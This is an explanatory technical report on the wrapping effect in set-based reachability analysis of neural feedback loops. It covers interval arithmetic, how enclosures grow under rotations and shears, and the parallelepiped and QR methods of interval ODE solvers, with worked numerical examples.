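# The wrapping effect in set-based reachability of neural feedback loops

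## What is computed when a neural feedback loop is verified step by step?

A neural feedback loop is a dynamical system in which a neural network reads the system's state and sets its control input. For a car, the state might be its position, heading and speed, and the input might be the steering angle. Control engineers call the system under control the plant and the network the controller. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "neural feedback loop". Other authors write "neural network control system" or "neural feedback system", as *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes.

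Verifying a loop means proving that it meets a requirement, such as keeping a car in its lane, from every starting state in a given set. No finite number of simulations can do this, because the set contains infinitely many states. Set-based reachability analysis follows the whole set at once by computing an enclosure for each time step in turn. An enclosure is a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can be in at that time, and it usually also contains some states the system cannot be in. If the enclosures grow too large, the proof fails even for a safe system.

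The wrapping effect is one cause of such growth. It arises when a tool repeatedly encloses a set in a shape that does not fit it, such as an upright box around a tilted square, and carries the extra space into the next step. According to *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* (Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov, 2005), the mathematician Ramon Moore first observed the effect in 1965 while working on interval methods for differential equations.

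### One control cycle

The plant usually evolves in continuous time, following a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u) with state x and input u, while the network acts only at separate instants. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) describes the standard model. A sampler reads the state at times 0, τ, 2τ, …, where τ is the control period. At time kτ, the network N receives x(kτ) and returns the input uₖ = N(x(kτ)), and the model treats its computing time as zero. The plant then evolves for a time τ with this input held constant, which is called zero-order hold. Each such period is a control cycle.

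The state at the start of a cycle determines everything that happens in it, so the cycle defines a map Φ from one sampled state to the next: xₖ₊₁ = Φ(xₖ). For a linear plant in discrete time, Φ(x) = Ax + B·N(x), where A and B are fixed matrices. For a nonlinear plant, Φ contains the solution of a differential equation, and some tools replace that solution with a numerical formula. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses the simplest one, Euler's, which adds to the current state its rate of change multiplied by the time step. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses a fourth-order Runge–Kutta formula. A proof obtained this way applies to the formula. Xie and Alanwar explain that extending it to the physical plant requires a bound on the formula's error at each step and a further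 enclosure for the times between samples.

Let R₀ be the set of initial states. The reachable sets at the sampling times then obey the recursion

Rₖ₊₁ = Φ(Rₖ) = {Φ(x) : x in Rₖ}.

### What an enclosure can prove

A tool starts from an enclosure E₀ of R₀ and at each step computes a set Eₖ₊₁ that contains Φ(Eₖ). Tools commonly do this by first bounding the network's output over all states in Eₖ, then propagating the plant under those inputs for one period. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes this alternation.

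The method is sound, meaning that every Eₖ contains the corresponding Rₖ. The proof is by induction. E₀ is chosen to contain R₀. If Eₖ contains Rₖ, then Φ(Eₖ) contains Φ(Rₖ), which is Rₖ₊₁, and Eₖ₊₁ contains Φ(Eₖ). Trouble can start because after the first step the tool works from its last enclosure rather than from Rₖ, so it also computes successors for any states in Eₖ that are not in Rₖ.

If no Eₖ up to the time horizon meets the set of unsafe states, then no trajectory is in an unsafe state at any of the sampling times. If some Eₖ lies inside a goal set, then every trajectory reaches the goal. Neither converse holds. When an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, the states in the overlap may be reachable or may be included only because the enclosure is too large, and we can't tell which from the enclosure alone. Xie and Alanwar's software therefore returns either PROVEN or UNKNOWN, and they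 stress that UNKNOWN carries no information, since it occurs both for unsafe systems and for safe ones with loose enclosures. No algorithm can settle every case because, as Schilling and colleagues note, whether a nonlinear system can reach a given state is undecidable.

Showing that a loop is unsafe requires a concrete trajectory that violates the specification. Akinwande and colleagues tested their tool CLIPPER on twelve problems from the 2025 ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, and searched for such trajectories by sampling. They count four of the twelve specifications as false and eight as true. CLIPPER proved six of the eight. For the other two, a quadrotor and a spacecraft docking manoeuvre, no tool in the comparison that supported the problem produced a conclusive result.

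### Why tools enclose the set again at every step

It would be better to carry the exact set Rₖ forward, but this is infeasible for most loops. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) calls the exact computation intractable in general for nonlinear plants with network controllers. A few classes of loop do allow it, and they show how much computation it requires.

The best-studied class combines a linear or piecewise linear plant with a network of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. It acts as a different linear function on each side of the surface z = 0, so it cuts the incoming set along that surface. If the initial set is a polytope, a region with flat faces, then the reachable set after each step is a union of polytopes. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear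 Systems* (2018) shows how to compute this union. A network with m neurons can have up to 2ᵐ on-off patterns, each with its own piece, and the next control cycle cuts every piece again. Schilling and colleagues warn that the number of polytopes may grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Hybrid zonotopes describe sets more compactly, using continuous parameters, binary parameters and linear constraints that relate them. In *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022), the number of parameters needed to describe the exact sets for a linear plant grows exponentially, so the paper turns to complexity reduction. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) reduces the growth to linear, with each time step adding four continuous parameters and one binary parameter per neuron. A network of 100 neurons run for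 20 steps still produces a set with 2,000 binary parameters. This description fits easily in memory, but a solver may have to search a vast number of combinations of binary values to check whether the set meets an unsafe region.

With smooth activation functions, the set representation itself can prevent exactness. Xie and Alanwar represent sets as images of a box under a polynomial map, and any such set can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities. The graph of the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) over an interval cannot be described this way, so no set in their class equals it, whatever the degree of the polynomials.

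Tools therefore use a fixed family of shapes that they can store and manipulate efficiently, and after each step they replace the result with an enclosing shape from that family.

### Boxes, intervals and sums of sets

Boxes are the least computationally demanding family. A box is a product of intervals, one for each state variable, so its sides are parallel to the coordinate axes. Storing a box in n dimensions takes only 2n numbers.

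In interval arithmetic, the sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and the difference is [a − d, b − c]. The product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. If [c, d] does not contain zero, dividing by it means multiplying by [1/d, 1/c]. Each rule gives exactly the values that can arise when the two operands vary independently. Software rounds lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up, so the computed interval still contains all these values despite rounding errors.

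Reachability analysis repeatedly uses two operations on sets. One is the linear image of a set X under a matrix A, which is the set of all points Ax with x in X. The image of a box is in general a tilted parallelepiped (in the plane, a parallelogram). If the box has half-widths r₁, …, rₙ, then the smallest box around its image has half-width |aᵢ₁|r₁ + … + |aᵢₙ|rₙ in direction i, and interval arithmetic computes exactly this box. The absolute values prevent positive and negative entries of A from cancelling.

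The Minkowski sum of two sets X and Y, written X ⊕ Y, contains every sum x + y with x from X and y from Y. If a linear system is subject to a disturbance from a set W, such as wind, its reachable sets obey Rₖ₊₁ = ARₖ ⊕ W. Tools use the same operation to add a bound on their own approximation errors. The sum of two boxes is a box, with the half-widths added. Like the interval rules, the Minkowski sum pairs every x with every y. This is appropriate for wind, which does not depend on the state, but it can include sums that never occur when x and y vary together.

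### Four causes of a growing enclosure

When the enclosures of a loop grow from step to step, four different things may be going on.

Wrapping error arises when the enclosing set cannot match the shape of the set it encloses. Neher and colleagues illustrate it with the map that sends (x, y) to (√2/2)·(x + y, y − x), a rotation by 45 degrees. They apply it to the square [0, √2] × [0, √2], which has area 2. The image is a square of the same area standing on one corner, with its corners at (0, 0), (1, −1), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Interval arithmetic returns the box [0, 2] × [−1, 1], which has area 4. Each interval is the exact range of its coordinate, but the box loses the relation between the two coordinates. For example, it contains the point (2, 1), although the first coordinate reaches 2 only when the second is 0. Half the area of the box is surplus, and a tool that continues from the box must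 rotate and enclose that surplus as well, so the error compounds.

Dependency loss happens inside a formula. Neher and colleagues take x/(1 + x) for x in [1, 2], whose true range is [1/2, 2/3]. Interval arithmetic computes [1, 2]/[2, 3] = [1/3, 1], which is four times as wide, because it allows x to be 1 in the numerator while it is 2 in the denominator. The equivalent expression 1 − 1/(1 + x) contains x only once, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range. Wrapping adds no error in this example because the true range is itself an interval.

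In a feedback loop, the network computes the control input from the state, so these are the two quantities most at risk of being wrongly treated as independent. Everett and colleagues describe methods that find the extreme values of the control input over the whole enclosure and then apply both extremes at every state. They call this excessively conservative, because a real controller would hardly ever output both extremes at the same state.

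Relaxation error comes from simplifying a nonlinear function. Everett and colleagues replace each activation function by linear upper and lower bounds that hold over the range of inputs the neuron can receive. For a ReLU neuron with inputs in [−1, 1], the best linear upper bound is (z + 1)/2, which gives 1/2 at z = 0, where the neuron outputs 0. If the inputs lie in [1, 3], the neuron outputs z, so the bounds can be exact. Approximating a plant's nonlinear terms by polynomials and bounding the approximation error produces the same kind of error.

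A loop with a single state variable shows the difference between relaxation error and dependency loss. Let the next state be x + u, with u = −max(0, x) and x in [−1, 1]. The next state is then the smaller of 0 and x, so its true range is [−1, 0]. Suppose a tool bounds max(0, x) from above by (x + 1)/2 and from below by x/2, and keeps both bounds as functions of x. The next state then lies between (x − 1)/2 and x/2, which gives [−1, 1/2]. The extra 1/2 is relaxation error. It depends on the choice of lower bound, and using x instead of x/2 would make the result exact. Tools therefore optimise the slopes of their bounds. If the tool instead keeps only the range of the input, [−1, 0], and adds it to the range of the state, it obtains [−2, 1], which is three times the true width. Both ranges are exact, so all of the excess is dependency loss.

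Intrinsic growth is the growth of the true reachable set. If each step doubles the state, an interval of width 1 becomes an interval of width 2, and any narrower enclosure would miss reachable states. For a linear system with step matrix T, Neher and colleagues measure intrinsic growth by the powers of T and compare it with the growth of the simplest interval method, which follows the powers of |T|, the matrix of absolute values. Under a rotation, for example, the true set stays the same size while the boxes around it grow.

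One generally cannot divide the final width of an enclosure among its four causes, because they amplify one another. For example, the relaxation of a ReLU neuron over [−r, r] leaves a gap of r/2 at zero, so if wrapping doubles the width of the enclosure, this gap also doubles the next time the network is evaluated. Everett and colleagues report a related difficulty with large initial sets, over which the network's relaxations become loose.

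### Two meanings of "wrapping effect"

Authors disagree on how much of this the term covers. In the narrow sense, it refers to shape alone. Lohner (2001), in *On the Ubiquity of the Wrapping Effect*, recalls that the effect was originally explained geometrically, with boxes around a rotating set of solutions including points outside the set. Akinwande and colleagues use the term this way when they write that CLIPPER, which outputs its sets as boxes, accumulates wrapping error as the reachable set rotates.

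In the broad sense, the wrapping effect is any loss that accumulates between steps. Schilling and colleagues use the term for the information lost when an analysis passes sets back and forth between a tool for the plant and a tool for the network. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, also attribute the compounding errors of methods that chain the two analyses directly to the wrapping effect. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, extends the term to overestimation from long chains of nested operations of any kind, and acknowledges that this goes beyond the traditional view. Neumaier also classes wrapping as a special form of dependence.

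The overlap arises because dependency loss is also a problem of ill-fitting shapes when viewed in the joint space of states and inputs. The pairs (x, u) that a controller u = −x/2 can produce form a slanted line segment, and a tool that stores the ranges of x and u separately in effect puts a rectangle around it. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A better-fitting shape for the state set does not help a tool that discards the link between state and input, and a tool that preserves this link may still put a box around a rotating set. From here on, this report uses "wrapping effect" in the narrow sense and notes where a source uses the broad one.

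## Why does the error grow from step to step?

Wrapping is easiest to study in a system whose reachable set never changes size, because there is then no intrinsic growth to confuse it with. Moore's own illustration from the 1960s has this property, and Neher and colleagues present it as the classical example. It is the pair of equations u̇₁ = u₂ and u̇₂ = −u₁, with u₁ starting in [0, 0.1] and u₂ in [1, 1.1]. The equations describe a weight on a frictionless spring, with u₁ as its position and u₂ as its velocity, in units that make one full oscillation last 2π. After a time θ the solution is

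u₁(θ) = cos θ · u₁(0) + sin θ · u₂(0)
u₂(θ) = −sin θ · u₁(0) + cos θ · u₂(0),

which is a rotation of the plane by the angle θ. The reachable set is therefore a square of side 0.1 that circles the origin and comes back to its starting place after every turn.

### The box around a rotating square

Suppose a tool advances time by θ, encloses the rotated set in a box, and starts the next step from that box. If the old box has half-widths r₁ and r₂, the new one has half-widths |cos θ|r₁ + |sin θ|r₂ and |sin θ|r₁ + |cos θ|r₂. A square box with half-width r becomes a square box with half-width (|cos θ| + |sin θ|)r, so it grows by the factor |cos θ| + |sin θ| at every step.

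At 45 degrees this factor is √2. A full turn takes eight such steps, so the box grows by a factor of (√2)⁸ = 16 per turn. Moore's square of side 0.1 ends up in a box of side 1.6 after one turn and 25.6 after two, although the true set is back where it began. A box drawn directly around the true set never needs to be more than √2 times as wide as the square. The rest of the growth comes from the corners of the previous box that lie outside the true set. The next rotation moves these corners to the sides, and the new box must be wider to contain them.

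An elongated box eventually grows by the same factor per step as a square one. At every step, the sum r₁ + r₂ is multiplied by |cos θ| + |sin θ|, and the difference r₁ − r₂ is multiplied by |cos θ| − |sin θ|, which is at most 1 in absolute value. Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, the sum therefore grows while the difference shrinks, and the box approaches a square.

### Why smaller steps do not help

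In most numerical work, shorter steps give smaller errors. Here they give larger ones:

| Rotation per step | Steps per turn | Growth per step | Growth per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 8 | 1.414 | 16 |
| 30° | 12 | 1.366 | 42 |
| 10° | 36 | 1.158 | 199 |
| 1° | 360 | 1.017 | 480 |

When θ is small, in radians, cos θ is close to 1 and sin θ is close to θ, so each step multiplies the width by about 1 + θ. A full turn takes 2π/θ steps, so it multiplies the width by a factor of about (1 + θ)^(2π/θ), which approaches e^(2π), or about 535, as θ goes to zero. Halving the step halves the relative excess added at each step but doubles the number of steps, so the total does not shrink. Shortening the steps to reduce a solver's approximation error can therefore make the wrapping worse.

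The 90-degree row is an exception because a quarter turn maps every box onto another box, so the enclosure adds no error. This exception has little practical use because the time step would have to match the system's period exactly, and a system that oscillates at several unrelated frequencies has no such step.

For any linear system u̇ = Bu, a short step of length h multiplies the state by approximately I + hB, where I is the identity matrix. Taking absolute values leaves the diagonal entries unchanged, since they are close to 1, and removes any minus signs from the others. In the limit of very short steps, the half-widths of the box therefore follow ṙ = B*r, where B* has the diagonal of B and the absolute values of its other entries. For the spring, this removes the minus sign that represents the pull back towards the centre, giving ṙ₁ = r₂ and ṙ₂ = r₁, whose solutions grow like eᵗ.

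Friction can offset the growth, but only if it is strong. If the amplitude of the oscillation decays like e^(−at), the boxes computed with very short steps grow like e^((1−a)t). They shrink only if a is greater than 1, which means the oscillation must lose more than 99.8 percent of its amplitude in every turn.

### The general law

The same calculation works for any linear map x → Ax, where each step multiplies the vector r of half-widths by |A|, the matrix of absolute values of A's entries. If the tool draws a new box at every step, the half-widths after k steps are |A|ᵏr. If it instead computed the true set after k steps and put a single box around it, they would be |Aᵏ|r. The only difference is whether one takes absolute values before or after multiplying the matrices.

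Each entry of Aᵏ is a sum of products of entries of A, and some of these products may have opposite signs and cancel. The corresponding entry of |A|ᵏ is the sum of the absolute values of the same products, so nothing cancels. For the 45-degree rotation, the top left entry of A² is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, but the top left entry of |A|² is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Therefore, no entry of |Aᵏ| is larger than the matching entry of |A|ᵏ, and the two matrices are equal when no products cancel. If the map changes from step to step, the comparison is between |Aₖ⋯A₂A₁| and |Aₖ|⋯|A₂||A₁|.

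Eigenvalues determine the long-run growth. A number λ, possibly complex, is an eigenvalue of A if Av = λv for some nonzero vector v. The spectral radius ρ(A) is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, and the size of Aᵏ grows roughly like ρ(A)ᵏ. The long-run growth factor is therefore ρ(A) for the true set and ρ(|A|) for the boxes, unless the starting set has no component in the fastest-growing direction. For a rotation, ρ(A) = 1 and ρ(|A|) = |cos θ| + |sin θ|. By a classical theorem, a matrix without negative entries always has an eigenvector without negative entries whose eigenvalue is the spectral radius. Neumaier applies this theorem to |A|. A box whose half-widths are proportional to this eigenvector keeps its shape and grows by a factor of exactly ρ(|A|) at every step.

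The error grows this way even when the initial state is known exactly, because rounding puts a tiny interval around the computed state in the first step. Neumaier shows that later steps enlarge this interval at least as fast as the powers of ρ(|A|). If each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to an uncertainty of 0.01 after about 93 steps, or fewer than twelve turns.

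Boxes can grow rapidly even when the system itself is stable. Revol (2023), in *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect*, describes a digital filter in which each output is 1.8 times the previous output, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a term from an input that stays between 9.95 and 10.05. The pair of the last two outputs evolves with the matrix A, whose rows are (0, 1) and (−0.9, 1.8). The spectral radius of A is about 0.949, so disturbances die out, and in ordinary arithmetic the output settles near 14. But the spectral radius of |A| is about 2.208. Starting from an interval of width 0.1, Revol's interval computation reaches a width of 117 after 10 steps and about 10³³ after 100.

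Revol also tests a method that uses the matrix Aᵏ to compute only every kth state. Since the powers of A shrink to zero, ρ(|Aᵏ|) is below 1 once k is large enough, and the intervals then converge. For this filter, the smallest k that works is 10. In the long run, enclosing the states in a box after every step multiplies the width by roughly 2,750 every ten steps, while enclosing them only after every tenth step multiplies it by 0.784. The method requires combining the steps before enclosing the result, which is easy for a fixed matrix but hard for a nonlinear system.

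Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, derives a version of the law that is not restricted to boxes. Suppose the tool encloses each set in a scaled copy of one fixed shape, a ball in some norm (a rule for measuring the length of vectors). The ball is a disc for ordinary length and a square if length means the largest coordinate. The matrix norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. The enclosure's radius grows by a factor of ‖A‖ at each step, or ‖A‖ᵏ after k steps, while the true set grows by a factor of at most ‖Aᵏ‖. Kühn concludes that the wrapping effect can be completely unrelated to the stability of the system.

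### Two ways of applying shears

A shear slides points parallel to one axis by an amount proportional to their distance from that axis. The matrix S = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] is an example. If the state is the position and velocity of a coasting car, S adds one second of travel to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged.

Repeating S makes the set longer and thinner. The k-fold product is Sᵏ = [[1, k], [0, 1]], and because S has no negative entries, |S|ᵏ is the same matrix. A box with half-widths (1, 1) therefore becomes (k + 1, 1) whether the tool encloses the set after every step or only once at the end. The box has k + 1 times the area of the slanted set inside it, but the extra space never makes later boxes wider than a single enclosure would be. The growth in position is intrinsic, because uncertainty about the car's speed makes its position more uncertain with every second.

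We can alternate S with a shear in the other direction, L = [[1, 0], [−1, 1]], which subtracts the position from the velocity. Applying L and then S crudely simulates Moore's spring with a time step of 1. L changes the velocity, and S then adds the new velocity to the position. The combined matrix is SL = [[0, 1], [−1, 1]]. Its cube is −I, so three pairs of shears rotate the plane by 180°, and six pairs return every point to where it started.

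If the tool draws a new box after every shear, the half-widths are Fibonacci numbers. They start at (1, 1) and become (1, 2), (3, 2), (3, 5), (8, 5) and so on. After six pairs of shears, the true set has returned to the original square, but the box has half-widths (377, 233) and nearly 88,000 times the area. In the long run, the larger half-width grows by a factor of about 1.618, the golden ratio, with each shear.

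The result depends heavily on how often the tool encloses the set in a box. With one box per pair of shears, the half-widths after six pairs are (13, 21). With one box per three pairs, they are still (1, 1), because the half turn maps the square onto itself. Repeating either shear alone causes no compounding. The compounding comes from the minus sign in L, which in the exact product cancels part of what S has added.

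Discs have the opposite strengths. Rotating a disc gives the same disc, so discs enclose Moore's oscillator without loss, and polygons with more faces lose less than boxes do. Under the repeated shear S, however, enclosing each image in a new disc multiplies the radius by 1.618 per step. After ten steps the radius has grown 123-fold, although a disc with only about ten times the original radius would contain the true set.

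### Growth without rotation

Explanations of wrapping usually feature a rotation, but Neumaier gives an example in which nothing rotates:

A = [[6.2, −3.8], [6.3, −3.7]].

This matrix has eigenvalues 2 and 1/2. It doubles lengths along the direction (1.9, 2.1) and halves them along the direction (2, 3), so it preserves area. The absolute values in each row add up to 10, so a square box becomes exactly ten times as wide at every step, while the true growth factor is 2.

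After one step, the tightest box around the image of a square is ten times as wide as the square, the same as with repeated boxing, because the doubling and halving directions are only about 8 degrees apart and the image is a long, thin sliver. But by the second step the results differ: the tightest box has half-widths 24 and 26 times the original, and repeated boxing gives 100 times. After ten steps, the larger half-width of the tightest box is about 7,200 times the original, and repeated boxing gives 10¹⁰ times.

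Neumaier obtained this matrix from a nonlinear differential equation whose solutions all stay bounded. Near one unstable equilibrium, the matrix approximates the motion over a time of (2/3) ln 2, or about 0.46. If the initial state is uncertain by a few units of 10⁻¹⁵, the true solutions stay within 0.002 of the equilibrium for 35 steps. Boxes that grow tenfold per step are more than 1 wide after about 15 steps, so they become useless long before the system has moved much.

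Shorter steps again make the box grow more. Halving the step raises its growth over the same period from a factor of 10 to about 24. In the limit of very short steps, the matrix B* described above gives a factor of more than 600, whereas the true factor is 2.

### Wrapping as numerical instability

Until about 2000, most researchers treated the wrapping effect as a geometric problem and looked for shapes that fit the solution set better. In *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, Nedialkov and Jackson proposed treating it as a problem of numerical stability instead. A numerical method is unstable if it amplifies its own errors even though the exact solution would damp them.

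The argument starts from an ordinary solver for u̇ = Bu, which computes single points without guaranteed bounds. At each step it multiplies the state by a matrix T, a polynomial approximation of the exact step, and makes a small new error. Later steps multiply that error by T again, so old errors fade if ρ(T) is less than 1. Moore's interval method uses the same matrix T but has to carry a box that contains the error. If wⱼ is the vector of widths of that box after step j, and zⱼ is the vector of widths of the bound on the new error, then

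wⱼ = |T|wⱼ₋₁ + zⱼ.

The interval method thus propagates errors through |T| and is stable only if ρ(|T|) is less than 1. Revol's filter meets the stability condition for point computation but not the one for interval computation. On this reading, reducing the wrapping effect means finding a scheme with a better error-propagation matrix, and eigenvalue calculations can replace complicated geometry.

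A solver cannot change the eigenvalues of T, which the problem determines, but it can look for coordinates in which taking absolute values widens the error box less. *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs* (Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher, 2016) describes a family of methods that store the box at each step j in coordinates given by an invertible matrix Cⱼ. Widths then propagate through |Cⱼ⁻¹TCⱼ₋₁| instead of |T|. Moore's method uses Cⱼ = I at every step, and the QR method is another choice of Cⱼ.

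An interval method can be unstable even without wrapping in the narrow sense. Nedialkov and Jackson (2001), in *Some Recent Advances in Validated Methods for IVP's for ODE's*, examine the equation ẏ = λy with λ negative, whose solutions decay to zero. An interval always fits a one-dimensional set, so its shape adds no error. The interval method can still diverge, because the bound on its approximation error is proportional to the size of the solution. In the simplest case, a first-order formula with a second-order error bound, the widths tend to infinity if |1 + λh| + (λh)²/2 is greater than 1, where h is the step. This happens when h exceeds about 1.24/|λ|, whereas Euler's method, the corresponding point method, remains stable up to 2/|λ|. Shorter steps help with this kind of instability, but not with wrapping.

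All of these results concern linear systems with constant coefficients. Nedialkov and colleagues acknowledge that such systems don't cover everything that matters, but they expect a method that performs poorly on them to perform poorly elsewhere. In a nonlinear system, the matrix of partial derivatives replaces A and varies over the enclosure, so a rigorous tool has to account for a range of matrices. In preliminary experiments, Revol replaced the entries of A with intervals about a thousandth as wide as the entries' values. In fewer than five steps, the results were millions of times wider than those for the fixed matrix.

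### Which systems are immune

If A has no negative entries, then |A| = A, so |A|ᵏ = |Aᵏ| for every k. The final box is then the tightest one possible, apart from rounding, however often a tool boxes the system. The repeated shear is one example. Another is a model of heat flowing between rooms, at least for short time steps, because a warmer room can only make its neighbours warmer. In continuous time, it is enough that the off-diagonal entries of B are nonnegative, because B* then equals B. The result therefore still holds if rooms lose heat to the outside, which makes the diagonal entries negative.

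For the same reason, wrapping error does not compound for some matrices with negative entries. Replacing a coordinate by its negative reflects every box into another box with the same widths, so it cannot affect wrapping. If flipping the signs of some coordinates turns A into a matrix without negative entries, the wrapping error does not compound under A. For example, the matrix [[0.9, −0.1], [−0.1, 0.9]] describes two competing quantities, each of which persists from one step to the next but reduces the other. Replacing one of these quantities by its negative makes every entry positive.

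For two variables, sign flips can work only if the diagonal entries are nonnegative and the other two entries do not have opposite signs. The spring fails this test because velocity increases position while position decreases velocity. Steering a car back to the middle of its lane has the same pattern, since the heading changes the car's sideways position and the controller responds to that position by turning the heading the opposite way. With more variables, one can draw each nonzero entry as a link between two variables, marked with the entry's sign. The flips exist exactly when every closed path along the links, followed in either direction, contains an even number of minus signs.

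The quarter turn is also harmless, since it maps boxes onto boxes even though it has a negative entry that no sign flip removes. Triangular matrices, whose entries below the diagonal are all zero, can cause wrapping, but the wrapping adds no exponential growth because their eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, so ρ(|A|) = ρ(A). For example, applying the matrix [[1, 1], [0, −1]] twice returns every point to its starting place, but if the set is enclosed in a new box at each step, the half-widths grow from (1, 1) to (k + 1, 1) after k steps. This excess grows only linearly with the number of steps, and the QR method uses this by choosing coordinates in which the error-propagation matrix is triangular.

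## How did interval solvers for differential equations reduce it?

Moore's solver for a differential equation u̇ = f(u) takes short time steps and computes each one twice, first crudely and then accurately. Neher and colleagues describe the procedure for a step of length h starting from a box uⱼ.

The crude computation looks for a box û that contains every solution throughout the step. The solver guesses û and tests whether the box uⱼ + [0, h]·f(û) lies inside it. If so, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that every solution starting in uⱼ exists and stays in û for the whole step. Otherwise the solver tries the computed box as its next guess, or shortens the step. For example, for u̇ = u with starting value u = 1 and h = 0.1, the guess [1, 1.2] gives 1 + [0, 0.1]·[1, 1.2] = [1, 1.12]. This lies inside the guess, so the solution stays in [1, 1.12] during the step.

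The accurate computation expands the solution in a Taylor series in h and uses û only to bound the truncation error. With terms up to h³, the example gives 1 + 0.1 + 0.005 + 0.000167, plus an error in (0.1⁴/24)·[1, 1.12]. This enclosure is about 5·10⁻⁷ wide, compared with 0.12 for the crude one.

The crude stage also limits the step length h. For u̇ = −λu with λ positive, no interval passes the test if h is greater than 1/λ. Neher and colleagues point out that a longer Taylor series does not relax this limit, which is essentially the same as for Euler's method.

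The simplest version of the accurate stage evaluates every Taylor term over the whole box uⱼ and adds the results. Since widths add in interval arithmetic, the enclosure can never shrink, even if all solutions converge. This dependency loss occurs because the terms all contain the same u. Solvers avoid most of it with the mean value form, which *Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2025), a French master's course, derives from the mean value theorem. This form evaluates a function at the midpoint of the box and adds the matrix of partial derivatives, bounded over the box, times the deviation from the midpoint.

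For a linear system u̇ = Bu, the step then becomes

uⱼ₊₁ = Tuⱼ + zⱼ₊₁,

where T is the Taylor polynomial of the exact step matrix and the small box zⱼ₊₁ bounds the new error. If the solver stores uⱼ₊₁ as an upright box, the widths still grow like the powers of |T|. The remedies below change how the solver stores the set.

### The parallelepiped method

A linear map sends a box to a parallelepiped, so a solver can store the set as a parallelepiped and avoid enclosing it in a new box. Moore was already working on coordinates that move with the solution in 1965. In the version that Neher and colleagues give, the solver keeps a centre cⱼ, a matrix Aⱼ and a box rⱼ centred on zero. Together they represent the set of all points cⱼ + Aⱼy with y in rⱼ. At the start, A₀ is the identity matrix and r₀ is the initial box shifted to the origin. Each step then has four lines:

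1. sⱼ₊₁ = midpoint of zⱼ₊₁
2. cⱼ₊₁ = Tcⱼ + sⱼ₊₁
3. Aⱼ₊₁ = TAⱼ
4. rⱼ₊₁ = rⱼ + Aⱼ₊₁⁻¹(zⱼ₊₁ − sⱼ₊₁)

Line 1 splits the new error into a known shift and a box centred on zero, and line 2 moves the centre. Line 3 includes the motion of the set in the matrix, so the old box rⱼ appears unchanged in line 4. The solver has to wrap only the new error. This error is an upright box, so the solver multiplies it by Aⱼ₊₁⁻¹ to express it in the coordinates of the parallelepiped and encloses the result in a box there. The solver also computes an upright box around the whole set at each step, but only to report it and to find the next error bound.

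On Moore's oscillator, Aⱼ and its inverse are both rotations. The inverse widens a square error box by a factor of at most √2, and later steps do not widen it again. Over a full turn of eight 45-degree steps, the half-width of rⱼ grows by less than ten times the error of a single step. The stored square therefore still has a side of almost exactly 0.1, whereas repeated boxing gives a side of 1.6.

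The method fails when Aⱼ becomes nearly singular, meaning that its columns point in almost the same direction. This happens if T has eigenvalues of different magnitudes, since repeated multiplication turns every column towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest magnitude. The stored set becomes a long, thin sliver, which the solver must lengthen enormously to cover the corners of an upright error box.

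Neumaier's matrix T, with eigenvalues 2 and 1/2, shows how fast this happens. Aⱼ = Tʲ and its inverse both grow like 2ʲ, so covering a new error of size e at step j takes a parallelepiped about 45·4ʲ·e in half-width, which is 47 million times e at step 10. With rounding errors of 10⁻¹⁶, the enclosure reaches a width of about 1 within two dozen steps, although the exact effect of the same errors would still be of the order of 10⁻⁸. Repeated boxing, which grows tenfold per step for this matrix, reaches a width of 1 after about 16 steps, so the parallelepiped only delays the breakdown.

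The solver must also compute a guaranteed enclosure of the inverse matrix, which eventually becomes impossible. Neher and colleagues write that the method works well only if all eigenvalues of T have the same magnitude, and that "breakdown of the parallelepiped method is a rule rather than an exception".

### Lohner's QR method

In his 1988 thesis at Karlsruhe, Lohner kept the moving coordinates but required the axes to stay perpendicular. His method uses the QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as the product of an orthogonal matrix Q and an upper triangular matrix R. The columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, so Q is never nearly singular, and its inverse is its transpose Qᵀ.

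The first two lines of the algorithm stay the same. The solver then computes TAⱼ as before, sorts its columns by decreasing length, factorises the sorted matrix as QR, and sets

Aⱼ₊₁ = Q
rⱼ₊₁ = (QᵀTAⱼ)rⱼ + Qᵀ(zⱼ₊₁ − sⱼ₊₁).

The solver encloses the new parallelepiped in a rotated rectangular box whose longest edge lies along the parallelepiped's longest edge. An edge's length here includes the width of rⱼ in that direction. The sorting matters because a rectangle aligned with the longest edge of a parallelogram has the least surplus area. Unlike the parallelepiped method, this method wraps the whole set at every step, because QᵀTAⱼ multiplies the old box rⱼ.

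A pure rotation causes no such loss. If T is a rotation and the stored axes are perpendicular, the columns of TAⱼ are also perpendicular. The factorisation therefore gives Q = TAⱼ and R equal to the identity matrix, up to signs and column order. The old box passes through unchanged, and the rectangle turns with the set. As in the parallelepiped method, the step then widens each new error by a factor of at most √2.

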